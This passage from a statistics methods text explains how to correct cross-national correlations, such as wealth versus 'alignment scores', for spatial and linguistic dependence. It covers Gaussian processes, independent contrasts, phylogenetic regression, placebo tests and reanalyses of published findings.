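Unlike Conley's method, a Gaussian process changes the slope. Suppose ℓ is 2,000 km and the smooth part makes up 80% of the variance around the line. The departures of A and B then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.78, and so do those of C and D. Subtracting B from A removes most of what they share, which makes the difference within a pair a precise comparison. The model therefore gives extra weight to that difference and less to the difference between the pairs. The slope is 0.67, between the 0.9 of the ordinary regression and the 0.5 of the fixed effects. If the smooth part were only 50% of the variance, the slope would be 0.79. The estimated covariance determines how much differences between regions count, whereas a researcher using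 fixed effects decides in advance to ignore them.

The model assumes that similarity fades at the same rate everywhere, so 500 km in Europe counts the same as 500 km in the Sahara, and a closed border makes no difference. With a few dozen countries, the estimate of ℓ is often imprecise, which is a good reason to average over plausible values, as Bayesian software does. Treating latitude and longitude as points on a plane distorts distances here too. If distances are measured along the earth's surface instead, the squared formula sometimes produces a matrix that is not a valid covariance matrix. Straight-line distances through the earth avoid both problems.

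### The dispute over spatial noise

Economists have argued about these corrections more than anyone else, because a large literature depends on them. Studies of historical persistence regress a modern outcome on something that happened in the same places long ago, such as present-day African incomes on the slave trade. They often report *t*-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 4 or 5, although about 2 is enough for significance.

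In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested whether spatial noise could take the place of the main explanatory variable in 27 studies, and in most of them it could. Spatial noise is random, but nearby places get similar values, so it forms patches like those on a weather map. Later papers used different sets of studies. *Understanding Persistence* (2020) added simple checks for spatial trends to 25 studies, and effect sizes typically fell by more than half. Kelly (2021) compared 20 studies with simulated noise, and few did substantially better.

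The current version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024, published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025) scattered 250 simulated towns over a square and gave them two unrelated noise variables. Without a spatial correction, the *t*-statistic exceeded 2 in 38% of simulations and 4 in 8%. A true 5% test required a *t* of 4.4. For estimating a mean, the 250 towns provided only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

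They then reran one leading regression from each of 30 published studies. Adding simple trends alone (latitude and world region for global studies) made ten of them insignificant, even with the original standard errors. Their full procedure replaces these trends with a flexible surface over the map and computes standard errors from a few very large clusters, usually four. With four clusters, a *t* of 1.96 has a p-value of 0.14, and significance at the 5% level requires a *t* of 3.2. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at that level under the full procedure.

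Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), one of the 30, used 64 countries to argue that the death rates of European settlers shaped modern institutions. That sample is about as large as in a typical AI value study. Adding three surface terms cut the estimated effect by more than half and the *t*-statistic from 4 to 1.5.

Persistence researchers have disputed this criticism. Claessens and colleagues cite a 2021 chapter by the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, *Persistence—myth and mystery*, for the claim that Conley errors deal with the problem well enough. Later econometric work has not supported that claim where dependence is strong. In *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference*, Müller and Watson (2022) instead assume a worst case, the strongest spatial correlation they are willing to allow. They compute the standard error from the broad patterns this correlation would produce across the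 map, then raise the critical value until the confidence interval covers the true value often enough. In later work they set the worst case at an average correlation of 0.03 over all pairs of places. The 60 countries in clusters of 6 already exceed this, with an average of 0.6 × 5/59 = 0.05.

For stronger dependence, Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, adapted the idea of a unit root from time series analysis. In a spatial unit root process, the expected squared difference between two places grows in proportion to the distance between them, without levelling off. Clustered errors, cluster fixed effects and Conley-type errors all produce spurious results on such data. Müller and Watson therefore subtract from each place's outcome and predictors a weighted average of the values in surrounding places, then apply the robust interval. In simulations from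 an earlier draft, *Spatial Unit Roots* (Müller and Watson, 2023), the robust interval gave 23% false positives on unit root data without this step and 3% with it. They acknowledge in the draft that the theory behind the step is incomplete.

Voth has since helped make these methods easier to use. *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth 2025) recommends first testing whether the outcome is only weakly dependent and, if that is rejected, testing for a unit root. Unless the tests clearly favour weak dependence, it recommends transforming both sides of the regression. The *Stata Journal* published the guide in 2026 as *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*.

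Their example is a well-known study of income mobility across 722 local areas of the United States. They write that correlations which lose significance after the transformation are "rare". Their own table is less reassuring. Of 22 correlations that were significant before it, 8 are not significant afterwards. (In the 2023 draft the intervals were narrower, and only one of the 22 lost significance.)

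Still, 14 of 22 is a much higher survival rate than 2 of 30. Both the methods and the data differ, and 722 areas within one country allow many more local comparisons than 64 countries spread over the world. AI value studies resemble the persistence studies in this respect. Conley and Kelly also stress that an insignificant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. With four clusters and a threshold of 3.2, many real effects would not reach significance.

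### A placebo test for alignment scores

The most useful tool from this dispute is also one of the easiest to apply. A placebo test replaces the predictor with something that can't have an effect and checks how often the regression finds one anyway. Shuffling wealth among countries won't do, because giving Sweden's wealth to Argentina destroys the spatial pattern that causes the trouble. Conley and Kelly simulate a fake predictor with the same pattern instead. For a study of wealth and alignment in 65 countries, the steps are:

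1. Run the planned regression and note the *t*-statistic for wealth.
2. Regress wealth on latitude and world region, and keep the residuals.
3. Estimate how those residuals are related across the map. Conley and Kelly use a correlation of exp(−*d*/θ) plus independent noise, which leaves two things to estimate: the range θ and the share of the variance that is spatial.
4. Draw a fake wealth variable for the 65 countries from a normal distribution with that covariance.
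5. Rerun the regression with fake wealth in place of real wealth, keeping the alignment scores, the other controls and the type of standard error.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times.

Suppose the real correlation is 0.35. With 65 countries, *t* is 2.97 and the ordinary p-value is 0.004. If 100 of 1,000 fake variables produce a *t* at least that far from zero, the placebo p-value is 0.10. The same runs also test the standard errors, because about 50 of the 1,000 fake variables should be significant at the 5% level if the standard errors are correct. If 270 are significant, the false positive rate is 27%, which is the median that Conley and Kelly report for the original persistence regressions.

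Normally distributed noise can't replicate a yes-or-no predictor such as "Western", so the researcher can keep the real predictor and instead simulate the alignment scores as a regional trend plus spatial noise. Conley and Kelly call this a synthetic outcome test. Only one of the 30 studies they examined passed it at the 5% level under the full procedure, with a p-value of 0.047.

Both tests are reliable only if the fake variables cluster like the real ones. Noise based on distance alone makes Portugal and Brazil almost unrelated, so the fake variables would cluster less than real wealth and alignment do. The remedy is to add a second noise component in step 3, with a covariance proportional to linguistic proximity, and to estimate its share along with that of the spatial component.

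## Correcting for shared descent

Corrections for descent use a family tree instead of a map to capture ties like the one between Portugal and Brazil. Biologists developed these corrections for species, and anthropologists then applied them to cultures, using a tree of languages.

Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 argument starts with an extreme case. Forty species form two groups of 20 close relatives that split from each other long ago. Within each group, two traits such as body size and litter size vary independently. But one group's ancestor happened to be large with large litters, the other's was small with small litters, and their descendants still resemble them. A scatterplot of the species then shows two clouds of points, and an ordinary test on all 40 finds a strong correlation, although all of it comes from the single split.

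Felsenstein's remedy was to correlate changes instead of values. This works because the changes along separate lineages are independent, even though related species have similar characters, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of a textbook on these methods. A tree of 40 species gives 39 comparisons. In the extreme case, 38 of them are within the two groups and show no relationship, and only one compares the groups with each other.

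In 1994 the anthropologist Ruth Mace and the biologist Mark Pagel proposed using the same methods on cultures. They used language trees as the record of descent that Tylor's table had lacked. Mace's *Introduction to Part II* (2005) repeats their example of nine related cultures in which one custom perfectly predicts another. An ordinary test gives the same p-value, 0.008, whether the two customs changed together on four separate branches or only once, in a common ancestor.

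### Independent contrasts on four countries

Countries A, B, C and D have new invented scores. A and B share a recent ancestor, as do C and D, and the two ancestors descend from one root, giving the tree ((A,B),(C,D)). All six branches have length 1.

| Country | Wealth | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.60 |
| B | 7 | 0.62 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 |
| D | 2 | 0.33 |

The ordinary correlation between wealth and alignment is 0.96, with a p-value of about 0.04. The method of independent contrasts replaces the four countries with three differences:

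1. Subtract one country from the other within each pair. A is 1 point richer than B and scores 0.02 lower. C is 1 point richer than D and scores 0.03 lower.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the total branch length between the two countries. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2, so the divisor is 1.41.
3. Estimate the values of each pair's ancestor. With equal branches this is the average, so the ancestor of A and B gets 7.5 and 0.61, and the ancestor of C and D gets 2.5 and 0.315.
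4. Lengthen the branches that lead to these ancestors, because their values are only estimates. For two descendants on branches of length $v_1$ and $v_2$, the extra length is $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$, which is 0.5 here. Each branch becomes 1.5 long.
5. Subtract one ancestor from the other and divide by the square root of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, which is 1.73.

| Comparison | Difference in wealth | Difference in alignment | Standardized wealth | Standardized alignment |
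|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.014 |
| C − D | 1 | −0.03 | 0.71 | −0.021 |
| Ancestor of A and B − ancestor of C and D | 5 | 0.295 | 2.89 | 0.170 |

The division by a square root comes from the Brownian motion model, in which a trait changes in small random steps. The variance of the difference between two cultures therefore grows in proportion to the time since they separated. Dividing puts old and recent splits on the same scale.

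The correlation of the contrasts has to go through the origin. Nothing determines whether to subtract B from A or A from B, so the average contrast has no meaning and the formula doesn't subtract it. With $u$ for standardized wealth and $v$ for standardized alignment,

$$r=\frac{\sum uv}{\sqrt{\sum u^2\sum v^2}}=\frac{-0.010-0.015+0.492}{\sqrt{9.33\times0.0297}}=0.89$$

The p-value rises to about 0.11 because the method counts the large gap between the two pairs as one change over a long period. The rise is not due to discarded data, since both tests have two degrees of freedom.

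In the numerator, the comparison between the ancestors contributes +0.492, while the two comparisons within pairs together contribute −0.025, because in both pairs the richer country has the lower alignment score. Without the comparison between ancestors, the correlation would be −0.98, though two contrasts are far too few to make that figure reliable. A corrected correlation of 0.89 can therefore still depend on a single split. In a study of 65 countries, a plot of all 64 contrasts takes a few minutes to draw and would show whether one or two deep splits produce the slope.

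### Regression with a family tree

Phylogenetic least squares does the same job as a regression. It keeps the countries as data points and tells the regression how similar their residuals should be:

$$y=X\beta+e,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(e)=\sigma^2V,\qquad \hat\beta=(X^\top V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^\top V^{-1}y$$

Each entry of *V* is the length of the path that two countries share, starting from the root. For the four countries,

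$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\1&2&0&0\\0&0&2&1\\0&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A and B share one of the two branches that lead from the root to each of them, so their residuals have a correlation of 1/2. A and C share no branches, so their residuals are uncorrelated. A regression that uses these correlations estimates a slope of 0.050 alignment points per point of wealth, compared with 0.056 in an ordinary regression. The contrasts give exactly the same slope and p-value as the regression with correlated residuals, because both methods use the same tree and the same model of change. Other predictors are easier to add to that regression than to the contrasts.

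A trait may follow the tree only loosely. Pagel's λ allows for this. It is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies every off-diagonal entry of *V*, so λ = 0 removes the covariance due to shared descent and λ = 1 leaves *V* unchanged. When every country is equally far from the root, λ is the share of the residual variance that follows the tree, much like the linguistic share that Claessens and colleagues estimated for values.

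| λ | Correlation of residuals within a pair | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.11 |

Software usually picks the λ that fits best, which can mislead in a small sample. In this example it would pick 0 and return the ordinary regression, with its p-value of 0.04. The residuals from that regression are −0.03 for A, +0.05 for B, −0.05 for C and +0.03 for D, so they are less similar within related pairs than between unrelated ones. But the likelihood at λ = 0 is only 2.6 times the likelihood at λ = 1, which is almost no evidence for either value. A researcher could truthfully write that the analysis "controlled for phylogeny" even though the result was the same as without the correction. With a few dozen countries, it is safer to report the result at λ = 1 as well, or to average over plausible values.

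Brownian motion also lets a trait drift without limit, whereas an alignment score based on similarity can't exceed 1. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, an alternative, adds a pull towards a long-run average. The correlation between two cultures is then $e^{-\alpha t}$, where *t* is the length of the path between them on the tree and α is the strength of the pull. With α = 0.35, the correlation is 0.50 for A and B, which are two branches apart, and 0.25 for A and C, which are four apart.

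As a shortcut, many researchers give each language family its own random effect. Jäger (2026) explains in *Computational Typology* that this treats all members of a family as equally related, so Spanish counts as being as close to Greek as to Portuguese. It also treats members of a young family such as Mongolic, which split 700 to 800 years ago, as no more alike than members of Afro-Asiatic, which is more than 10,000 years old. Continent fixed effects likewise treat all members of a group as equally related.

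Jäger compared the methods on an old claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the ordinary correlation was 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.44. Jäger then combined family effects with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process on a world tree, which fitted far better than family effects alone. In this model, changes in the number of speakers and in the number of sounds along the branches had a correlation of −0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02. The association remained only between families, where the correlation was 0.58.

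Some correlations survive this kind of correction. In the same study, languages that put grammatical markers before the word also tended to put prepositions before the noun, and these two traits still changed together along the branches, with a correlation of 0.35 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. Mace reports a similar contrast in country-level data. An uncorrected analysis linked the sex ratio at birth to brideprice, a payment by the groom's side to the bride's family, but the link arose only because low sex ratios and brideprice are both common in African cultures, and it disappeared after the correction. The sex ratio among adults did correlate with brideprice, as expected if men pay more when women are scarce.

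Some critics complain that such methods lose statistical power because they find fewer significant results. Mace answers that power is the probability of detecting a relationship that exists, so a method is not more powerful because it also "detects" many that don't. Mace is right about the false positives, but a study with few independent changes has little power whichever method it uses.

Phylogenetic least squares also has a built-in bias. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, warn that it attributes similarity to shared descent before any other cause. Neighbouring cultures are often related, so a custom that spread quickly between them will look inherited. The remedy is to estimate the share due to geographic proximity at the same time, as Claessens and colleagues did. Even then, the model attributes to shared environment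 only what shared descent and proximity leave unexplained.

### Traits that are either present or absent

Differences make little sense for yes-or-no traits, so Pagel devised a separate test for them in 1994. Two such traits put each culture in one of four states. For example, a culture may or may not have cattle, and may trace descent through the father or the mother. A simple model has four rates of change, for gaining cattle, losing cattle, and switching the rule of descent in either direction. A second model lets each rate depend on the state of the other trait, which makes eight rates. If the second model raises the log-likelihood by more than about 4.7, the link between changes in the two traits is statistically significant at the 5% level.

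Mace and Clare Holden applied the test to cattle and descent and found that the second model fitted significantly better. Cultures that adopted cattle were more likely to become patrilineal. An ordinary correlation can't show which change came first. The test's result depends on the tree used, so Pagel and Andrew Meade later tested dowry and monogamy on more than 500 possible trees of the Indo-European languages, weighting each tree by its probability. Dowry and monogamy were still significantly correlated.

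For AI studies this test is less useful than regression. It handles only two traits at a time, so it can't include controls. It also requires both traits to have evolved along the tree. Even then, a single joint change inherited by many descendants can make the result significant. A researcher could apply the test to a "Western" label and an alignment score, but would first have to convert the score to yes or no at an arbitrary cutoff, which discards most of its information.

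### The objection that cultures borrow

Critics have argued that a tree is the wrong model for culture, because cultures often borrow customs from each other and the branches of a tree never rejoin. Borrowing could distort the language tree itself, or tests of other traits even when the tree is correct.

The language trees are fairly robust to borrowing. Greenhill, Currie and Gray (2009), in *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?*, simulated languages that borrowed from each other and then tried to reconstruct the trees. Realistic amounts of borrowing had little effect on the branching order, though the estimated dates of the splits tended to be too recent. According to Evans and colleagues, the method recovered trees very close to the originals even when languages borrowed about 15% of the traits every 1,000 years. The trees were less accurate when borrowing was concentrated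 among a few branches.

It is harder to say whether other traits follow the tree. Mace argues that borrowing can help a test of whether two traits are linked. Copying the plough from neighbours counts as a change, just as inventing it does. If a society that copies the plough then acquires another custom common among plough users, that is strong evidence of a link, especially if the society belongs to a distant branch. The argument fails if both customs spread whether or not they are useful, because they could then arrive together by accident, but Mace considers this rare.

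In *Comparative Methods for Studying Cultural Trait Evolution*, Nunn, Borgerhoff Mulder and Langley (2006) simulated one society spreading across an empty grid over 60 generations until 36 societies filled it. Societies died out, settled empty neighbouring cells, copied traits from neighbours, and changed at random. Each society had two traits, which had no effect on each other. Without copying, independent contrasts gave 5.1% false positives, close to the intended 5%, while ordinary tests gave 30.5%. More copying raised the false positive rate of both methods, but it rose faster for contrasts, which at some settings gave more false positives than ordinary tests.

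In those simulations, a society always copied both traits together. Currie, Greenhill and Mace (2010), in *Is horizontal transmission really a problem for phylogenetic comparative methods?*, repeated the simulations and also let societies copy each trait separately. When traits were copied separately, their phylogenetic method gave accurate answers for unrelated traits even at the highest rate of copying, while ordinary regression often reported a correlation. When traits were copied together, both methods gave inaccurate answers. Separate copying also weakened real correlations.

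Nunn, Arnold and colleagues (2010), in *Simulating Trait Evolution for Cross-Cultural Comparison*, accepted this result and investigated why paired copying does harm. The estimated correlations were still centred on zero, but their variance was about three times what it should have been. Two traits that are copied together have their own shared history, which differs from the history of the societies, so the method was using the wrong tree. Both sides therefore agree that correcting with a tree works well for inheritance and tolerates separate borrowing, but underestimates the uncertainty when both variables spread together.

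Paired borrowing is the more worrying case for a study of wealth and alignment. Colonial governments, for example, brought languages, schools and commercial law together, and all of these may affect both a country's wealth and its alignment score. Religions also spread views on divorce, abortion and obedience together. At the highest rate of copying in the 2006 simulations, a society with four neighbours had a 48% chance of receiving their traits in each generation. Nunn and colleagues considered such rates unlikely for most data, but named the spread of Islam in parts of West and East Africa as a possible example.

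The retention index, a common measure of how well traits fit a tree, gives some indication of how much borrowing has taken place. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a better fit. The anthropologist Mark Collard and colleagues found an average of 0.59 for 21 cultural data sets and 0.61 for 21 biological ones, which suggests that cultures are about as tree-like as species. In their 2010 simulations, Nunn and colleagues found that an index above about 0.60 usually meant little borrowing. But a low index was weak evidence of borrowing, because fast change lowers the index even when there is none.

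Different parts of a culture can also have different trees. Evans and colleagues point out that it would make no sense to reconstruct the history of Christianity on a tree of Indo-European languages, since the religion spread long after those languages had split. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that cultural amalgamation has made these societies more alike in religion. Evans and colleagues recommend testing whether each trait fits the tree before using a method that assumes it does. Contrasts and Pagel's test for yes-or-no traits both make that assumption. A regression that estimates λ allows for a tree-like pattern without assuming one, so it is the better default for survey data.

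### Countries on a language tree

Even on a perfect language tree, a country can belong in many places. Nigeria, for example, has hundreds of languages from several families. Contrasts require each case to have exactly one place on the tree. Regression works better for such countries because it needs only a covariance matrix. The linguistic proximities that Claessens and colleagues averaged over speakers can replace *V*. Averaging keeps the matrix mathematically valid, and so does setting its diagonal to 1, because this can only raise the diagonal entries.

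Migration causes errors that averaging over languages won't fix. In the United States, descendants of German, Italian and Polish immigrants mostly speak English at home, so a language tree groups them with the British. In Vanuatu, many people arrived from the New Guinea region after the first settlers, but the first settlers' languages survived. Evans and colleagues note that a tree based on vocabulary still shows the original expansion.

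Conquest can replace a language while much of the population stays. Many Bolivians and Peruvians who speak Spanish at home have ancestors who spoke Quechua or Aymara, and they didn't necessarily adopt Spanish views on family or religion with the language. Hungarian came to central Europe with conquerors from the east, so a language tree places Hungary near Finland and Estonia and far from Austria, with which it shared a monarch for almost four centuries. The regression then models Hungary's residual as correlated with Finland's. Rerunning the analysis with Hungary next to Austria, or with Hungary left out, shows whether its placement affects the results. If many countries in a sample have such histories, genetic distance is a useful second check.

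The trees contain mistakes. The world tree that Jäger used covers 3,399 languages and was built by computer from lists of 105 basic concepts. Of the 84 established families with at least four languages in the tree, 59 each form a single branch. But Greek appears next to Germanic, Armenian lies outside the rest of Indo-European, and the sampled Afro-Asiatic languages fall into seven separate groups. Jäger treats the tree as a guide to expected similarity, not as a true history. That is reasonable, but a study with many Arabic-speaking countries should check how the tree places their languages.

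Researchers who distrust every available tree can still compare pairs of countries. Bromham and colleagues note that these comparisons are independent if the two members of each pair are more closely related to each other than to any other culture in the study. A pair might be Finland and Estonia, or Malaysia and Indonesia. The researcher counts how often the richer country in a pair has the higher alignment score. With 20 pairs, at least 15 must agree in direction for the result to be significant at the 5% level. This test needs no branch lengths or λ, and a single deep split can't produce the result. But it ignores the size of the differences and leaves out every country without a partner, so it misses weak relationships. In the example of A, B, C and D, both pairs contradict the claim that wealth raises alignment.

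### Future tense and saving

A well-known WVS result shows how much can depend on the choice of correction. In 2013 the economist Keith Chen divided languages by how strictly they mark the future. English speakers have to say that it "will rain" tomorrow, while German speakers can say that it "rains" tomorrow. Chen hypothesized that a language that separates the future from the present makes the future feel more distant, so its speakers save less. He compared respondents in the same country with similar incomes, education and families. Those whose language did not require a future marker were about 30% more likely to have saved money that year.

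Comparing people within one country rules out differences in national pensions or taxes, but it doesn't remove Galton's problem. In Belgium, Dutch speakers are compared with French speakers, and in Switzerland, German speakers are compared with speakers of French or Italian. Both cases contrast a Germanic language with Romance ones, so any other difference between those two traditions could explain both results. The large number of respondents doesn't help, because everyone who speaks the same language has the same value of the predictor.

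The linguists Seán Roberts and James Winters had earlier collected absurd correlations of this type, including one between tonal languages and acacia trees. In 2015 they and Chen reanalysed the saving data, correcting for both the ancestry and the location of languages. The corrections generally weakened the link. It remained fairly robust in several tests, but it was not significant under the strictest controls for relatedness when they analysed individual respondents instead of averages. A researcher who had run only one of these tests could therefore have reported either a solid finding or none. Roberts, Winters and Chen concluded that experiments and case studies would do more to settle the question than further correlations across cultures.

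## Which corrections hold up when tested

The link between future tense and saving grew weaker or stronger depending on the correction, so researchers need to know which corrections to trust. They can't tell from a published correlation alone, because nobody knows its true value. They have therefore tested the corrections on simulated data with a known answer, compared how well they fit real data, and used them to rerun published analyses.

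### One model for geography and language

The most complete correction combines a Gaussian process over distance with random effects that follow a language tree:

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta x_i+g_i+l_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The outcome of country *i*, such as its alignment score, equals an intercept, plus a slope times the predictor, plus a country effect correlated by geography, plus a country effect correlated by language, plus an independent error. The two country effects give any pair of countries the covariance

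$$\eta^2\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\ell^2}\right)+\sigma_L^2L_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $L_{ij}$ is their linguistic proximity. Suppose geography accounts for 30% of the variance around the regression line and language for 50%, the length scale is 2,000 km, and Portugal and Spain have a linguistic proximity of 0.8 (all invented figures). Their departures from the line then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.69. For Portugal and Brazil, geography contributes almost nothing and language contributes about 0.5.

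Claessens shows in the online tutorial how to fit each country effect with brms, a package for Bayesian regression in R. A model with both effects takes one line:

```
outcome ~ predictor + gp(latitude, longitude) + (1 | gr(country, cov = linProx))
```

The analyst chooses prior distributions and supplies a table with each country's name, outcome, predictor, latitude and longitude, and a linguistic proximity matrix whose row and column names match the country names. The matrix must be positive definite, which it isn't if two countries have identical rows. Multiplying all off-diagonal entries by 0.999 fixes this. The software estimates how fast similarity fades with distance, but it takes the linguistic proximities as given, so errors in that matrix affect the result directly. The same package can fit a beta regression, which suits alignment scores between 0 and 1.

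Researchers who don't want to choose priors can use generalized least squares instead. Bromham and colleagues used it to fit spatial and linguistic covariances together, with the R package nlme.

The tutorial's examples use simulated data for 36 rich countries. In the spatial example, the slope falls from 0.55 to 0.32 after the correction, and its 95% interval widens to between −0.13 and 0.74. In the language example, the slope falls from 0.38 to 0.30, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.63. Claessens writes that the relationship "goes away" in the language example, which is too strong, because the slope shrank by only about a fifth and the new interval includes large effects as well as zero.

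The software also gave warnings about the language example. Bayesian software represents each parameter's plausible values with thousands of random draws, and successive draws resemble each other. For the residual variation, the 4,000 draws held only as much information as 59 independent ones. Claessens considered the fit reasonable, but a study for publication should run the model for longer. The difficulty is understandable because 36 countries with one observation each provide little information about how much variation follows language and how much is independent. The estimated standard deviation of the language effect ranged from 0.03 to 1.23.

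### How rarely researchers correct

Few published analyses use corrections this thorough. From cross-national articles published up to 2018, Claessens and colleagues selected the 50 with the most citations per year on economic development and the 50 with the most on cultural values. They coded all 4,308 cross-national analyses in these articles. At least one analysis included some correction in 42% of the articles on economic development and 8% of those on values, but the estimated shares of individual analyses with a correction were 5% and 1%.

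Claessens and colleagues also counted a control for latitude as an attempt to correct for non-independence, whether or not it worked. The most common control was a fixed effect for each region. Articles on values in higher-impact journals were less likely to include a control, and Claessens and colleagues found no trend over time in either field.

### Tests on 236 simulated nations

Claessens and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated pairs of variables for 236 nations. Nations shared part of each variable's variation according to their geographic or linguistic proximity, and the rest was independent for each nation. The shared part made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the variation, which they call weak, moderate and strong autocorrelation. In the tests for false positives, the two variables had no effect on each other. For each combination of settings, they created 100 datasets and fitted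 eleven regression models to each dataset. The table shows how often the models produced false positives when both variables were strongly autocorrelated.

| Control | False positives, spatial data | False positives, language-tree data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | Above 50% | Little change |
| Language family fixed effects | Above 50% | 32% |
| Conley standard errors (geographic or genetic distance) | At least 40% | Little change |
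| Continent fixed effects | 35% | Little change |
| Mean of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
| Gaussian process over latitude and longitude | 23% | Still too many |
| Random effects correlated by language | Still too many | No excess |
| Gaussian process and language effects together | About as good as the Gaussian process | About as good as the language effects |

With 100 datasets per setting, these rates are imprecise. The true rate behind the 23% could be from about 16% to 32%, and the gap between 36% and 32% could easily be chance. The larger differences are clear, though. Controlling for latitude is nearly useless against either kind of dependence. Controlling for the average within 2,000 km works on spatial data but does almost nothing about dependence from shared descent.

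A correction should also detect real relationships, and researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of doing so (80% power). Under strong spatial autocorrelation, continent fixed effects and the 2,000 km average fell short of 80% for a true correlation of 0.3, while the Gaussian process reached it. On language-tree data, only the models with language effects reached 80%, and that was for a true correlation of 0.5.

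The joint model is therefore the best default for a researcher who doesn't know whether the data follow geography or language, but it still doesn't bring the false positive rate down to 5%. The Gaussian process gave 15% false positives under moderate spatial autocorrelation and 23% under strong autocorrelation. If its errors are normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 1.6 times as wide to reduce the 23% rate to 5%. A result that only just excludes zero after the Gaussian process correction is therefore weak evidence.

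The power figures also don't apply to AI studies, which cover far fewer than 236 nations. Even with 65 fully independent countries, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 68% of the time, and no correction can raise that to 80%.

The power figures also depend on where Claessens and colleagues placed the true correlation, which was only in the independent parts of the two variables. Under strong autocorrelation, those parts make up a fifth of each variable, so a true correlation of 0.3 produces a correlation of only about 0.06 between the full variables. This design favours methods that remove whatever neighbouring countries share. If wealth raised alignment, the wealth that neighbours have in common would raise it too, and a correction would discard part of the evidence. *Non-Independence of Nations* shows that, depending on the causal assumptions in the simulation, the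 same kind of control can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce bias.

Each simulated dataset also had only one kind of dependence. Real data often have both kinds, so the simulation did not test the joint model on the problem it is meant for.

### Whether the winning model had an advantage

Wolfer and Koplenig raised a more basic objection in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*. Claessens and colleagues generated the data from proximity matrices and then gave the same information only to the Bayesian models. Statisticians call this leakage, because the models receive information about the answer that they wouldn't have in practice. Wolfer and Koplenig report that once they controlled for it, the Bayesian models did no better than most of the other methods.

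The objection applies most clearly to the language effects, which removed every excess false positive on language-tree data. Those models were given the exact matrix used to generate the data. The Gaussian process was given only latitudes and longitudes, so it had to estimate how similarity declined with distance, and it still produced 23% false positives. This suggests that much of the language effects' success came from having the right matrix.

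In their reply, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and colleagues correctly point out that the common controls fail whether or not a better model exists. Wolfer and Koplenig's result does not justify using latitude or continent fixed effects. But Claessens and colleagues also say that the Bayesian models succeed only if their assumptions match how the data arose. No researcher has the true matrix for values or alignment scores, so a sensible precaution is to fit the joint model with several plausible matrices and report how much the slope changes.

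Real data avoid the problem of leakage because they weren't generated from a matrix. Jäger modelled sounds and speakers in 1,182 languages and found that including a language tree greatly improved the fit. The log Bayes factor favoured the tree model by 752 over a model that treated languages as independent, and by 133 over one with only family effects. A log Bayes factor of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1. The tree model also gave the best predictions for languages that Jäger held back.

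The better-fitting model did not always change the conclusion. For sounds and speakers, the correlation within families was already close to zero (−0.07) with family effects alone, so either model would have shown that the claim was unsupported. For prefixes and prepositions, family effects alone gave an interval of −0.67 to 0.98 for that correlation, which is too wide to be very informative. Using the tree narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero.

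These comparisons strongly support modelling descent in detail, but they cover grammar and sounds, which a language tree should fit best. A tree may fit opinions about divorce much less well, and 65 countries give far less information about the fit than 1,182 languages. Jäger's models also left out contact between neighbouring languages.

### Twelve published correlations

Claessens and colleagues then reran some of the correlations from their literature review. Data were publicly available for 47 of the 100 articles. They worked through these until they had reproduced the original results for six correlations on economic development and six on values. They registered this list before they ran any corrected model, so they could not pick correlations they already knew would fail.

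Most correlations shrank, some by as much as half. Six of the twelve had 95% intervals that included zero after the correction, four concerning economic development (controlling for geography) and two concerning values (controlling for language).

These results don't show that half of all cross-national findings are wrong. Even if the twelve were a random sample of published correlations, the share with intervals that include zero could be anywhere from 21% to 79%. For values alone, where the count was two out of six, the range is 4% to 78%. Some of the studies were also small, with as few as 28 countries, so they could easily miss a real effect.

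Claessens and colleagues say they can't reject the original claims outright. They mostly reran the first and simplest analysis in each article, with a single predictor and no other controls, and the fuller analyses might hold up better. They also didn't model ties through colonial history, flights or social media. They suggest that researchers draw a diagram of the causes they have in mind, then add controls such as former colony or post-communist status where the diagram shows they are needed.

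They also checked whether correlations shrank more when the outcome was more strongly clustered, as the theory predicts. The estimates were in the predicted direction, but twelve cases were far too few to tell whether the pattern was real.

### Parasites and politics

Other reanalyses each focus on one claim. Psychologists have argued that societies with many infectious diseases become more traditional, more religious and less open to outsiders, because these habits limit contagion. Bromham and colleagues tested 16 such links by regressing eight cultural traits on a current and a historical measure of parasites. At the 5% level, 14 links were significant before the correction for location and language, and 11 afterwards. At the stricter threshold appropriate for 16 tests, the number fell from 13 to 7.

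The correction changed some coefficients much more than others. The coefficient linking historical disease to democracy went from −8.8 to −0.6, close to zero, while the one for traditionalism barely moved, from 0.52 to 0.53. One reported result looks wrong: for religiosity and historical disease, the correction cut the standard error by about 95%, which gave a *t*-statistic of 91. A sample of fewer than 50 countries can't plausibly provide such precision, so the fitting procedure probably failed in that case. In models like this, a correction for dependence that makes a result vastly more certain is a reason to be suspicious of the fit.

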